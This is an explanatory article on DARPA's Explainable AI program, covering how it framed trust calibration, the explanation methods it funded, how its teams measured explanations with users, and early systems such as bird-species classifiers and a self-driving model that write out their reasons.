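# DARPA's Explainable AI program and explanation for military users

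## Why DARPA wanted AI that explains itself (2015–2017)

Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) was a research program of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-range research for the US Department of Defense. From 2017 to 2021, DARPA paid university and company teams to build AI systems that show users why the system produced a given output. In this field, an explanation is whatever the system shows for that purpose, such as a highlighted image, a similar example, a diagram or a sentence. DARPA drew up the program in 2015, according to XAITK, the website of the program's software toolkit. The agency published its call for proposals on August 10, 2016.

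DARPA's call, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), describes two users. One is an intelligence analyst. An algorithm searches large amounts of data and recommends activity to investigate, and the analyst has to decide which items deserve more time and which to report as evidence. Some of the recommendations are false alarms. The algorithm may also get worse as conditions come to differ from its training data, a problem known as model drift, and the analyst has to notice when this happens. The other user is a test operator of a new autonomous system, such as a drone. After testing it, the operator must decide how to use it on later missions, including some that its designers never planned for.

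The analyst judges one output at a time, while the operator judges the system as a whole. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, which DARPA cited in the call, made the same distinction between trusting a prediction enough to act on it and trusting a model enough to deploy it. David Gunning, the program's manager, briefed potential bidders the day after the call came out. His slides, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), listed six questions a user would want to ask an AI system: why it acted as it did, why it didn't do something else, when it succeeds, when it fails, when to trust it, and how to correct its mistakes. A good explanation of a single decision answers the first two, but it may not tell the user when the system fails, which is what the operator most needs to know.

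### What rule-based systems could show

DARPA described the problem as partly a result of AI's success. Early AI programs reasoned with symbols that people could more or less read, and they could print their steps. The standard example is MYCIN, a 1970s Stanford program that identified the bacteria behind a patient's infection using if-then rules its builders had collected from experts.

*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a session with MYCIN. The program asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY instead of answering. MYCIN prints Rule 037. The program has already established that the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen. If the patient did not catch it in hospital, there is strong evidence, with a weight of 0.8, that it belongs to the family Enterobacteriaceae.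 The doctor types WHY again, and the program prints Rule 003, which uses the family to identify the exact organism. The doctor can also type HOW and the number of any statement to see how the program reached it. For the gram stain, the program replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question that the doctor had answered.

MYCIN could do this because its programmers had built every rule from a library of 60 basic elements, each with an English template, so the program could turn any rule into a sentence. During a session it also kept a tree of its goals, the rules it had tried for each, and why any rule had failed. The explanation came directly from that record. Later researchers would call it faithful, meaning that it gave the factors that actually determined the output.

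A learned model has no such rules to print. Its designers supply examples and a procedure that adjusts numbers inside the model until its outputs fit the examples. A neural network that recognizes trucks may contain millions of these numbers. An engineer could print every multiplication that led to the answer "truck". The trace would be as complete as MYCIN's, but an analyst would learn nothing from it because hardly any of the numbers stand for something with a name.

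Nobody at DARPA proposed going back to rule-based systems, which had proved too expensive to build and too brittle for real conditions. Their explanations had not satisfied people either. Gunning and Aha point out in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019) that a summary of a system's inner workings is not a sufficient explanation.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

DARPA wanted users to "appropriately trust" AI systems. It described these users as "future warfighters" on its *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* web page. The idea of appropriate trust comes from earlier research on autopilots, ships' navigation systems and factory controllers, which Lee and See reviewed in *Trust in automation* in 2004.

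Trust and reliance are different, though everyday speech often treats them as the same. Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. A user who trusts a system expects it to help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is what the user does, which for the analyst means accepting or rejecting a recommendation. Trust influences reliance but does not fully determine it. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, and operators' confidence in their own skill also affects the decision.

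Calibration is the match between a person's trust in a system and what the system can do. Lee and See credit the idea to Bonnie Muir in 1987 and to Lee and Neville Moray in 1994, and they give examples of both too much trust and too little. Pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and failed to take over even as it crashed the plane. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Some paper-mill operators, by contrast, refused to use automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. For users of AI advice, the corresponding errors are over-reliance, which means accepting wrong outputs, and under-reliance, which means rejecting correct ones.

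Suppose an algorithm gives an analyst 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right. The analyst decides correctly by accepting a right recommendation or rejecting a wrong one. Three analysts might respond as follows.

| Analyst | Accepted | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 80 | 80 |
| Judges each case | 81 (76 right, 5 wrong) | 5 of 20 | 4 of 80 | 91 |
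| Accepts 81 at random | 81 (about 65 right, 16 wrong) | about 16 of 20 | about 15 of 80 | about 69 |

The analyst who accepts everything would probably give the higher trust score on a questionnaire. If a new explanation display persuaded the analyst who judges each case to accept everything too, acceptance would rise from 81 to 100. That analyst would now accept the 4 right recommendations rejected before, but also 15 more wrong ones, so correct decisions would fall from 91 to 80. A developer who measured only trust or only acceptance would report that the display worked.

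The random analyst accepts 81 percent of the recommendations from a system that is right 80 percent of the time. The two rates nearly match, but the analyst makes fewer correct decisions than if they had accepted everything. The analyst's trust lacks what Lee and See call resolution and specificity, which mean that trust should rise and fall with the system's ability from one function to another and from one moment to the next. Calibrated trust therefore has to match the system's reliability in each case. If both kinds of error are equally bad, an analyst who knows only the 80 percent average can do no better than accept every recommendation. To be right more often than that, the analyst needs information about individual cases, and an explanation is one way to supply it.

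One kind of error may do more harm than the other. Judging each case prevents 15 errors of over-reliance but adds 4 of under-reliance, so accepting everything is the better policy if missing a right recommendation does more than 3.75 times as much harm as following a wrong one. An analyst looking for signs of an imminent attack might well judge the harm to be that great. Even then, the argument for accepting everything depends on the harm each error does and how often the system is right, not on how much the analyst likes the system.

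The second analyst can tell good recommendations from bad ones by using a mental model, which is the user's own understanding of how the system works and when it succeeds or fails. An analyst who has worked out that the algorithm mistakes farm machinery for military trucks knows to check a recommendation from farming country again. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017), an update on the program, included a diagram of how explanation should help. The explanation revises the user's mental model, the better mental model improves performance, and appropriate trust replaces whatever trust or mistrust the user began with. Each of these steps could fail separately, and the program's measurement scheme included tests for most of them.

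Lee and See advised designers to "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust." Their review also gives reason for caution about adding pictures to a recommendation, because pictures can increase trust and reliance even when the advice is wrong. In studies of target-detection aids, more realistic images made people trust and rely on the system's cues more. Pilots were also more likely to follow an aid's advice blindly when it came with detailed pictures.

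### Three strategies

In its call for proposals, DARPA described three strategies for making AI explainable, cited existing research for each, and left bidders free to combine them or propose something else.

"Deep explanation" means changing or adding to neural networks to make their inner workings easier to interpret. DARPA's first example was *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013). A convolutional network processes an image in a series of layers. Researchers could already visualize what the first layer responds to, because it works directly on the pixels, but the later layers were much harder to interpret. Zeiler and Fergus projected the activity of a feature deep inside the network back to the pixels, which revealed the structures in a patch of the image that had activated it. This shows what one part of the network detects, but not whether the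 final answer depended on that part, which is the more pressing question for the analyst.

A team could also replace the opaque model with one that people can read, a strategy DARPA called "interpretable models." In *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis*, Letham, Rudin and colleagues (2015) developed Bayesian Rule Lists, a method that learns a short series of if-then statements from data. It first collects combinations of features that occur often enough to be useful, then searches through possible orderings of them, favoring lists with few rules and few conditions per rule. From the passenger records of the *Titanic*, it produced a list of four lines. Adult males had a 21 percent chance of survival. Among everyone else, third-class passengers had a 44 percent chance, first-class passengers 96 percent, and the rest 88 percent. A reader can run down the list for any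 passenger and see the reason for the prediction, much as a doctor could with MYCIN, although here a computer found the rules.

In the strategy called "model induction", the developer leaves the original model alone and experiments on it from outside. DARPA's example was the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, known as LIME, which works on any classifier. To explain why a classifier put a message in a certain category, LIME makes many copies of the message with random words deleted and runs each copy through the classifier. It then fits a simple model to the results, one that just adds up a weight for each word present. Written out, LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimizes

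L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L = Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))².

Here *f*(*z*) is the classifier's output for an altered copy *z*, *g*(*z*) is the simple model's estimate of that output, and π(*z*) is a weight that shrinks as the copy gets further from the original message. The term Ω(*g*) penalizes complexity, in practice by capping the number of words in the explanation. The user sees the few words with the largest weights in the simple model. For images, LIME grays out patches instead of deleting words.

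In one of their test cases, a classifier sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and was right on 94 percent of the messages held back for testing. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22 percent of the training messages, and 99 percent of those belonged to the atheism group. The classifier would have been close to useless on messages from anywhere else, but its accuracy figure did not reveal this. Ribeiro and colleagues also found that people without expertise in machine learning could use LIME's explanations to pick which of two classifiers would do better in the real world, a task closer to the test operator's than to the analyst's.

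LIME's explanations are approximations, and its inventors described where they fail. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", highlighting patches of the image cannot show why, because the tone covers the whole picture. If the model behaves erratically even for small changes to the input, a simple sum of weights may fit it badly. DARPA was willing to accept explanations even further removed from the original computation. Under the same heading, it invited systems that would "rationalize" plausible explanations by generating stories.

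### The assumed price in accuracy

DARPA based the three strategies on an explicit assumption that there is "an inherent tension" between how accurately a model predicts and how easily people can understand it. Deep learning was often the most accurate method and the least explainable, while decision trees, which sort cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, were the easiest to explain but less accurate. Gunning showed bidders a chart with accuracy on one axis and explainability on the other, and the program aimed to make the methods more explainable while keeping accuracy high. The explainability axis was labeled "notional", and the positions on it were based on judgment rather than experiments with users.

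One of DARPA's own examples did not fit the chart well. Letham and colleagues reported that their rule lists predicted about as well as the best machine-learning algorithms of the time. Using the records of 12,586 patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, they built a list for predicting strokes that was more accurate than the scoring system doctors were using and just as easy to read. The call nonetheless mentions rule lists among techniques worth pursuing "even if their performance is less than optimal". DARPA had some reason to be cautious, because medical records already have columns such as "hypertension" and "diabetes" that can go straight into a rule. Drone video consists of pixels, so a system has to identify objects such as trucks and people before any rule can use them, and in 2016 deep learning was the best way to do that.

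The newsgroup classifier raises a different doubt, about the chart's other axis. Its measured accuracy of 94 percent was misleading, and only an explanation revealed that. When test data share the quirks of the training data, some of the accuracy an opaque model seems to gain may disappear when the model is used.

Lee and See had anticipated a related choice. They wrote that the algorithms that perform best can be very hard to understand, so a simpler, less capable system might serve better in some circumstances because people would know when to rely on it. DARPA responded by funding many approaches at once to give later developers a range of designs to choose from. In 2021, the program's leaders returned to the question of how far accuracy and explainability conflict.

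### Teams, problems and timetable

Full proposals were due November 1, 2016. Gunning had told bidders to expect eight to twelve development teams, each with roughly $800,000 to $2 million a year. DARPA chose eleven, which at those rates would total about $9 million to $22 million a year. Every team had to build both an explainable model and an interface to present its explanations, because DARPA expected progress to come from machine-learning researchers and specialists in human-computer interaction working together.

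The teams worked on two problem areas, one for each of the two users. In data analysis, a system learns to classify events, such as two trucks being loaded, in video, images and other records, and the analyst decides which results to pursue. In autonomy, a system learns by trial and error (reinforcement learning) to carry out missions in a simulator. It explains its behavior in a review afterwards, and the operator decides which tasks to give it in future. DARPA wanted explanations of the higher-level decisions that matter to a mission and had little interest in fine motor control.

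Teams led by the University of California, Berkeley, the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) and the company Charles River Analytics worked on both autonomy and data analysis. Oregon State University, Carnegie Mellon University and the research company PARC worked only on autonomy. The remaining five, SRI International, Raytheon BBN, Rutgers University, Texas A&M University and the University of Texas at Dallas, worked only on data analysis.

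In November 2017, Gunning listed six of the eleven teams under deep explanation. Among the other five, the Dallas team built models from probability and logic instead of deep learning, and Texas A&M trained simple models to imitate deep ones. Rutgers planned to explain an output by showing selected training examples next to it, so a user who saw a face classified as angry would also see similar faces and contrasting ones.

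A twelfth team, from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), handled the psychology. DARPA asked it to spend the first year summarizing what psychologists know about explanation, and then to build a computational model that could predict how well a given explanation would work. DARPA planned to check the predictions against the developers' results.

The Naval Research Laboratory served as the government's evaluator, a role DARPA had not opened to bidders. The program started in May 2017 with an 18-month phase in which each team demonstrated its system on a test problem it had chosen. In its call, DARPA planned annual evaluations for the next 30 months, up to the spring of 2021, on common problems set by the evaluator. Existing machine-learning methods and a basic interface would serve as the baseline.

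## How the program measured an explanation (2017–2021)

DARPA required its teams to run experiments with users because nobody has a way to calculate whether an explanation helps people, as engineers can calculate a model's accuracy from a set of test cases. According to Gunning and Aha, the agency's first list of possible measures covered users' satisfaction, mental models, task performance and trust, with "extra credit" for systems that let users find and correct errors. The team led by IHMC had to turn this list into usable tests.

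William Clancey's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research* lists the group's members as Robert Hoffman, Gary Klein, Shane Mueller and Clancey himself, who had worked on MYCIN's explanations in the 1970s. They began by reading what philosophers, psychologists and builders of tutoring software had written about explanation. The resulting review, *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), urged AI researchers to report their participants, instructions, procedures and control conditions as experimental psychologists do. The advice was basic because many of the program's computer scientists would be running experiments on people for the first time in their careers.

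### From explanation to reliance

*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) bases its measures on the chain in Gunning's 2017 diagram, which runs from the explanation through the user's mental model to performance and trust. Suppose an analyst starts using a system that finds military trucks in aerial images. Initial instruction gives the analyst a rough mental model of the system. The system then recommends an image and highlights a vehicle's wheels. The analyst revises the mental model to include that the system seems to recognize trucks by their wheels, so it may miss a truck whose wheels are hidden by mud. With this better mental model, the analyst makes better decisions about which recommendations to pursue and learns when to rely on the system, so their trust becomes calibrated.

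The same chain can also lead to miscalibrated trust. An analyst who sees several neat highlights on real trucks may conclude that the system always picks out trucks, and then accept a false alarm when it flags a combine harvester as one.

The team proposed a test for each link. Researchers would judge the explanation itself for "goodness" and ask users whether it satisfied them. They would then test users' mental models, performance, and trust and reliance. If performance fails to improve, a developer can use the separate tests to find out whether users misunderstood the explanation or understood it but could not use it.

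Every link between measures was a hypothesis, and Hoffman and colleagues cited evidence that some links do not always hold. In one study, people ran a simulated industrial process well despite a limited and even incorrect understanding of it. In another, people who drew better diagrams of a system were no better at predicting what it would do. A good result on one measure is therefore weak evidence of a good result on the next.

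### Goodness and satisfaction

Goodness is a judgment of the explanation apart from any particular user or task. The team wrote a checklist of seven yes-or-no items, such as "The explanation of how the [software, algorithm, tool] works is sufficiently complete." Researchers who had not built the system were supposed to fill in the checklist.

Those researchers would have trouble answering that item from the explanation alone, because they would have to know what it left out. They would have the same trouble judging whether it was true. Hoffman's 2019 slides, *Conceptual Model and Measurement Issues for Explainable AI*, put "Veridicality or Fidelity" at the top of the criteria for good explanations in the research literature, but the checklist has no item for it. An explanation composed to fit the output, without reflecting what produced it, could pass every item if it was clear and detailed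 enough.

Users rate their own satisfaction after working with the system. The scale has eight statements, such as "This explanation of how the [software, algorithm, tool] works seems complete," and users mark each from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). The team defined satisfaction as the degree to which users *feel* that they understand the system. That feeling is easy to record, but it can be quite different from actual understanding.

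An adapted version of one of the team's test explanations, about a car's cruise control, shows the difference. The original explains that the device stores the car's speed when the driver switches it on, reads the current speed from a sensor on the drive shaft, and accelerates when the car falls below the stored speed. It also says that the device can stop accelerating downhill but does not brake. If a developer left out that last point, a driver might read the shortened version, find it clear, and give it 38 points out of 40.

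The driver then takes a failure prediction test, guessing whether the cruise control will hold its set speed on ten stretches of road. Six are flat or uphill, and four are steep descents on which the car will run too fast. The driver predicts success on all ten, so gets six right and misses all four failures. Someone who had read no explanation and assumed that the device always works would have scored the same. With the missing sentence restored, the driver could get all ten right, yet the satisfaction score could rise by only two points. The driver could not mark the shortened version down for omitting something they had never heard of.

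The team had only weak evidence that the scale worked. At a DARPA meeting, 35 people rated whether each item was essential, useful or unnecessary for measuring satisfaction. Eight students and junior researchers at IHMC then used the scale to rate explanations written to be good or bad. The good ones averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.00. The raters must have used the nine-item draft, since the final eight items allow at most 40 points. The difference was large, but with eight raters it was not statistically significant by the usual standard. The bad explanations were sparse and padded with irrelevant details as well as partly wrong, so their low ratings do not show that users can spot an error in a well-written explanation. Hoffman and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the scale was valid.

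Users might well miss such an error. *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* (2022), a critique of how AI researchers use the word, cites evidence that people tend to accept even weak explanations if they have the right structure.

Dodge and Burnett (2020), of the program's Oregon State team, argued in *Position* that goodness, the less popular of the two measures, deserved more work because developers make far too many design decisions to test each one on users. Their example was a system that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend and explains each prediction by citing similar people in its training data. In one case, the system predicted "likely to reoffend" but reported that only 2 of 8 similar people had done so. The explanation could undercut the prediction because the classifier had not reached its answer by looking up similar people.

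A developer could remove such contradictions by changing the template. If 20 of 80 similar people had reoffended, the new version would mention the 20 and leave out the other 60. Dodge and Burnett wrote that most people would call this a worse explanation, but the field had no way to measure how much worse. A user who saw only the new version might well find it more convincing. They suggested running a template on a whole set of test cases and examining thousands of explanations at once. A participant in a two-hour study sees only a few and could easily miss the ones that contradict themselves.

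### Mental models

To find out what users have understood, researchers can ask them to think aloud, draw a diagram, find planted mistakes in an explanation, or predict what the system will do. Hoffman and colleagues listed eleven such methods and recommended using more than one. A typical interview question is whether the user can imagine situations in which the system "might lead to error conditions, wrong answers, or bad decisions". This is close to what the test operator in DARPA's call needed to know.

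To score interview responses, the team suggested breaking an expert's explanation into its parts and counting how many of them appear in the user's account. One expert explanation of cruise control contained ten concepts, seven relations between them and six complete propositions. A user with a good memory could score well by repeating most of the parts without being able to apply them.

Testing prediction is quicker. Researchers show users new cases and ask what the system will do, preferably along with how confident they are and why. The result depends heavily on which cases the researchers choose. Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 pictures correctly, and the user can recognize everything in them. The user can score 90 percent by predicting the true label every time, without knowing anything about the classifier. Only predictions on the ten pictures the classifier gets wrong can show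 whether the user understands it, and a single overall score may obscure those results.

Dodge and Burnett had used the prediction task in their experiments and found it noisy. Nearly everyone could predict some of the system's decisions, even without an explanation, and hardly anyone could predict others. Neither kind of decision helps researchers compare explanations. Their participants chose among four possible actions, so guessing would be right a quarter of the time. In a system with hundreds of possible actions, almost nobody would pick the exact one, and researchers would need a defensible way to give partial credit for a near miss. Participants' interest in the task and experience with it also affected their scores, regardless of the explanation.

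Prediction is a noisy measure, but it is the program's most direct check on an explanation that is satisfying and false. If someone had explained the newsgroup classifier described earlier by pointing to words such as "God" and "church", when it had really relied on message headers, users would probably have found the explanation reasonable. They would have started to make wrong predictions as soon as researchers showed them messages with the headers removed. If every test message had kept its header, the stated reason and the real one would usually have led to the same answer, and the false explanation would have passed.

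Because these tests take so much work, Hoffman and colleagues suggested that researchers could examine the mental models of 10 to 12 participants. If the mental models matched the participants' performance, later studies could measure performance alone. That is a small group for such a decision, since with 12 people, a correlation of 0.5 between understanding and performance would not be statistically distinguishable from zero.

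### Task performance

Researchers measure task performance without a questionnaire, by recording how many decisions the user gets right with the system's help, how long the decisions take, and what kinds of errors the user makes. One measure the team proposed was the number of practice cases a user needs to reach a set standard. They hoped it would put very different systems on a "level playing field".

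This measure is closest to what DARPA cared about, but it makes it hard to tell how much the user and the system each contributed. If an analyst and a system together get 90 of 100 cases right, the system may have supplied all 90 answers while the analyst approved everything. Hoffman and colleagues acknowledged that researchers cannot neatly separate the performance of the user, the system and the two together.

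They also wrote that perhaps the most powerful way to evaluate a system is to see how easily prospective users can be persuaded to adopt it. This conflicts with the rest of their scheme because, by their own account, many users would be willing to adopt a system with shallow explanations. Adoption therefore has the same weakness as a count of accepted recommendations.

### Trust and reliance

In the program's list of measures, "appropriate trust and reliance" meant the user's ability to know when to trust the system's recommendations and when not to. The recommended trust scale does not measure this ability. Users rate eight statements, including "I can count on it to be correct all the time," from 1 to 5, as they do on the satisfaction scale.

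An analyst whose system is right 80 percent of the time ought to disagree with that statement and agree with another item on the scale, "I am wary of the [tool]", which counts as a sign of low trust. The better the analyst understands the system's limits, the lower the trust score is likely to be. A developer who tried to raise the score would be rewarding the kind of trust that DARPA had set out to prevent. Researchers can measure calibration only by counting right and wrong decisions, as in the earlier table of three analysts.

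The team argued that the scale was valid because it resembled older ones. Most of its items came from a questionnaire about cruise control, and they overlapped with those of a widely used scale from 2000. This resemblance is some evidence that the scale measures trust as an attitude, but not that it measures whether the trust is deserved.

A user's trust can also change during a session. A skeptical user may come to trust a system for good reasons, then see it make a mistake that no human would make and start rejecting everything. One questionnaire at the end would record only the rejection. Hoffman and colleagues advised the program to measure trust repeatedly, even after individual recommendations. Matt Turek took over the program from Gunning in 2019, and his slides, *Explainable AI (XAI)*, later listed "Measures can change over time" among the takeaways from the program's user studies.

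### Four conditions

The Naval Research Laboratory, with IHMC's help, gave the teams a template for their first experiments, which Gunning and Aha describe. It had four conditions so that the teams could compare scores, and comparing each pair answered a different question. In three conditions, users worked with the new system and saw an explanation for every output, only part of each explanation, or no explanation. In the fourth, they used one of the best existing systems that could not explain their outputs.

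| Comparison | What changes | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Full explanation and no explanation | The display; the model stays the same | The effect of showing explanations |
| Full explanation and partial explanation | One or more parts of the explanation | What the missing parts contribute |
| No explanation and baseline system | The model | What is lost or gained by using an explainable model |
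| Full explanation and baseline system | Both the model and the display | Whether the whole package improves on existing technology |

Suppose users decide 78 of 100 cases correctly with the baseline, 74 with the new system when it shows no explanations, and 80 when it shows them. A team that compared only the full system with the baseline would report a gain of 2 cases. The no-explanation result shows that switching to an explainable model lowered the score by 4, the kind of accuracy loss DARPA had expected, and that adding explanations raised it by 6. For a method such as LIME, which does not change the original model, the baseline and the no-explanation system can be the same.

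The template had no condition in which people worked without AI, so it could not show whether the person and the system together did better than the person alone. It also had no dummy explanation, one that looks right but carries no information. If people accept weak explanations that have the right structure, some of the difference between the first two conditions in the table may come from the mere presence of an explanation. Partial explanations test this only partly because they still contain real information.

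### What changed on the way

The teams ran their first evaluations in the fall of 2018. The program's leaders dropped the common problems planned for the second phase because they thought they would learn more from many approaches in a wide range of settings. Without common problems, they could not rank the results. For example, if explanations raise users' scores by ten points in a drone simulator and by five in image search, nobody can tell whether the drone team had the better method or the easier problem.

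IHMC also could not produce the computational model that DARPA had wanted. The team instead produced descriptive models, such as the chain from explanation to reliance. Researchers could use these to decide what to measure but not to predict the outcome, so a developer with a new kind of explanation still had to test it on people.

According to Turek, the program's studies had about 12,700 participants. Of these, 1,900 were guided by a researcher, in person or by video. The other 10,800, or 85 percent, worked on their own, for example on Amazon's crowdwork site Mechanical Turk. Unsupervised participants can easily fill in a satisfaction scale or make predictions, but it is much harder to find out how they reason because nobody is there to ask follow-up questions. Crowdworkers are also doubtful stand-ins for intelligence analysts.

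The evaluators had no common problems to compare, so they turned to the quality of the experiments. In the program's final year, a team led by Eric Vorm of the Naval Research Laboratory built an Explanation Scoring System, which graded the design of user studies. Its criteria covered each study's task and subject area, its explanations and interface, its choice of users, its hypothesis, and how the researchers had collected and analyzed the data. A careful experiment that found no benefit could score higher than a sloppy one that reported a large benefit. This was a sensible standard for a research program, because little can be learned from a badly designed study, but the scores were of little use to a military buyer choosing between explanations.

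### Second thoughts at IHMC

The IHMC team came to see its first model as too simple. *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), an update of its measurement guide, calls the original chain "deficient" as a psychological model but still useful for deciding what to measure. It also warns that people may feel satisfied with an explanation when their understanding is piecemeal or flawed. The new satisfaction scale has seven items instead of eight. It drops the item on whether the explanation helped the user judge when to trust the system and when not to, which makes the scale an even poorer guide to calibration.

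The team mainly objected that the chain treated users as passive, assuming they would understand a system once it gave them an explanation. Hoffman and several co-authors argued in twelve principles for designers, published in 2023, that people explain a system to themselves using whatever material it gives them. People want explanations most when something surprises them, and may ignore explanations otherwise. In one experiment on nutrition choices, people made better decisions when they saw an explanation without the recommendation it supported, apparently because they had to think for themselves. Hoffman and his co-authors also called for experiments with realistic tasks and representative users, which would rule out much of the cheap online testing that researchers had come to depend on.

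The team also developed a scale for the explanations themselves. *Scorecard for Self-Explaining Capabilities of AI Systems* (Klein, Hoffman and Mueller, 2021) described an early version, which grew out of discussions with the program's developers. *Evaluating machine-generated explanations* (Hoffman, Jalaeian and colleagues, 2023) revised it into seven levels, based on how much an explanation helps users work out the system for themselves.

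A heat map that highlights part of an image is at level 1. Examples that the system got right are at level 2, and examples that it got wrong are at level 3. Level 4 explanations give the system's decision rules, and level 5 explanations give the reasons for its failures. At level 6, users can change an input and see whether the output changes. At level 7, they can also correct the system, which then improves its model and explanations. The step from level 2 to level 3 matters most for over-reliance, because heat maps and successful examples may encourage unwarranted trust, while failures give users a chance to discover that they misunderstand how the system works.

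The researchers tested the Scorecard on 34 systems described in recent papers. At first, two raters agreed on only about half of them. After discussion and some changes to the definitions, agreement rose to 70 to 87 percent, and the raters resolved the remaining disagreements by talking them through. Because the researchers revised the definitions using the same papers they were scoring, the final agreement does not show that new raters would reach the same scores.

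The scoring rule is also generous, because a system receives the highest level that any part of its explanation reaches. Adding a single example of a failure to a set of heat maps can move it from level 1 to level 3. The researchers based the order of the levels on theories of learning and did not test whether users perform better with higher-level explanations. No level requires anyone to check the explanation against the model, so an invented set of decision rules would look like a level 4 explanation.

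*"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* proposes to fill this gap with something like a nutrition label, which would rate an explanation's faithfulness separately from its accuracy, its interpretability and how elaborate it is. Later researchers have had many measures to choose from for such a label. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of methods for evaluating explainable AI, found more than 400 metrics in 362 sources and reduced them to 41 distinct types. It treats plausibility and fidelity as separate goals, a distinction that the IHMC checklist could not record.

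Experiments on people working with these systems have been much rarer. Hoffman (2022) searched for reports on explanation from the program's years and found only 28 that included machine-generated explanations. Only six compared types of explanation by how well people and the AI performed together.

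## Early systems that put their reasons into words (2016–2020)

The program's checklists and scales did not measure whether an explanation was true of the system. This matters most for free-text justifications, which are reasons written in ordinary sentences. Unlike a heat map, which is calculated from the model, a written justification can come from a second network that has only learned what reasons usually sound like.

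DARPA had encouraged such sentences from the start. It invited systems that would "rationalize" by generating stories, and it suggested in its 2016 call that a team could train a second deep network to write explanations without first working out what the original network's features stood for. It cited one paper for this idea, which researchers at Berkeley and the Max Planck Institute for Informatics had released five months earlier.

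### Reasons for naming a bird

*Generating Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Akata and colleagues, 2016) described a system that names the species of a bird in a photograph and gives a reason. For example, it might write that a bird is a Kentucky warbler because it is yellow with a black cheek patch and a black crown. The researchers called this kind of sentence a justification, which points out how the visible evidence fits the answer. They distinguished it from an introspective explanation, which describes how the system reached the answer, for example by reporting that a certain filter in the network was highly active. They chose justifications because a sentence about filters is little use to someone who doesn't know how computer vision works.

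The system starts with an image classifier that names the right species 84 percent of the time. A second network receives the image features and the predicted species and writes the sentence one word at a time. It learned from part of a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 species. People had written five sentences describing the bird in each photograph. Hendricks and her co-authors stressed that these people were not explaining why the bird belonged to its species.

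Descriptions often leave out the marks that distinguish one species from another, so the researchers added a reward. They trained another classifier to guess the species from the sentence alone, and rewarded the generator when that guess was likely to be right. "A black bird" would earn little because it fits many species, while a mention of the white nape would earn more for a white-necked raven. The generator learns to mention features that are visible in the photograph and typical of the species, but neither the descriptions nor the reward contains information about why the image classifier chose its answer.

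The researchers also gave the generator the wrong species. Given a photograph of a cliff swallow and the label "painted bunting", it described a small bird with a red belly and a blue head, colors that were not in the picture. If the classifier had made that mistake, the system would have given the user invented evidence for it. Someone with a clear view of the bird might notice that its belly was not red and reject the answer, but an analyst with a blurred image might not.

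Two experienced bird watchers ranked sentences from five versions of the system for 91 images. The full version had the best average rank, 2.78, where 1 is best. A version that wrote from the species name alone came a close second with 2.92, even though its sentences were the same for every picture of a species and so could not have reflected how the classifier handled any particular one.

*Context-aware Captions from Context-agnostic Supervision* (2017), by other researchers, calls the method's output "post-hoc rationalizations". The program's software toolkit, XAITK, still included the method. Its *Natural Language Explanations for Fine-grained Image Classification* states that the training sentences do not need to be explanations.

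### A car that gives reasons

With money from the XAI program, Berkeley researchers next tried to make a system's written explanations reflect how it made its decisions. In *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018) built a driving system that explains its actions in writing, for example that the car is slowing down because it is approaching an intersection and the light is red. They called an explanation introspective if it was based on the system's internal state, and a rationalization if it only justified the behavior afterwards. They thought rationalizations could help people accept self-driving cars but were less useful for understanding what caused the car's behavior. In the program's terms, a rationalization might raise users' trust without calibrating it.

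The first of the system's two parts is a controller, which takes the latest four frames from a dashboard camera, along with measurements such as the car's speed, and predicts how the car should accelerate and change course. Its convolutional layers turn the picture into a grid of 240 regions and describe each region with 64 numbers. An attention mechanism then gives each region a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The controller multiplies each region's numbers by its weight and adds up the results, so a region with a weight near zero contributes almost nothing to the sum. The weights form an attention map when drawn over the picture, a type of saliency map that the controller produces as it runs.

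The second part, the sentence generator, receives features from the video and the controller's commands, and writes a description of the action followed by a reason. The researchers trained the controller first and then froze it, so that training the generator could not change how the car drove. The generator also weights the regions of each frame, and the researchers compared three ways of doing this. With strong alignment, the generator uses the features that the controller has already weighted, so the two share one map of weights. With weak alignment, the generator makes its own map but is penalized during training if it differs from the controller's. In the rationalization version, the generator makes its own map without a penalty.

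The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of proportions departs from another. For a single frame it is

D = Σ c(i) · (log c(i) − log s(i)),

where *c*(*i*) is the controller's weight on region *i* and *s*(*i*) is the sentence generator's. Training adds up *D* over the frames and multiplies the total by a constant, which was 10 in the version that people later rated. Suppose a picture has only three regions and the controller puts most of its weight on a traffic light.

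| Region | Controller | Generator A | Generator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic light | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Car ahead | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Roadside trees | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Divergence *D* | | 0.03 | 1.17 |

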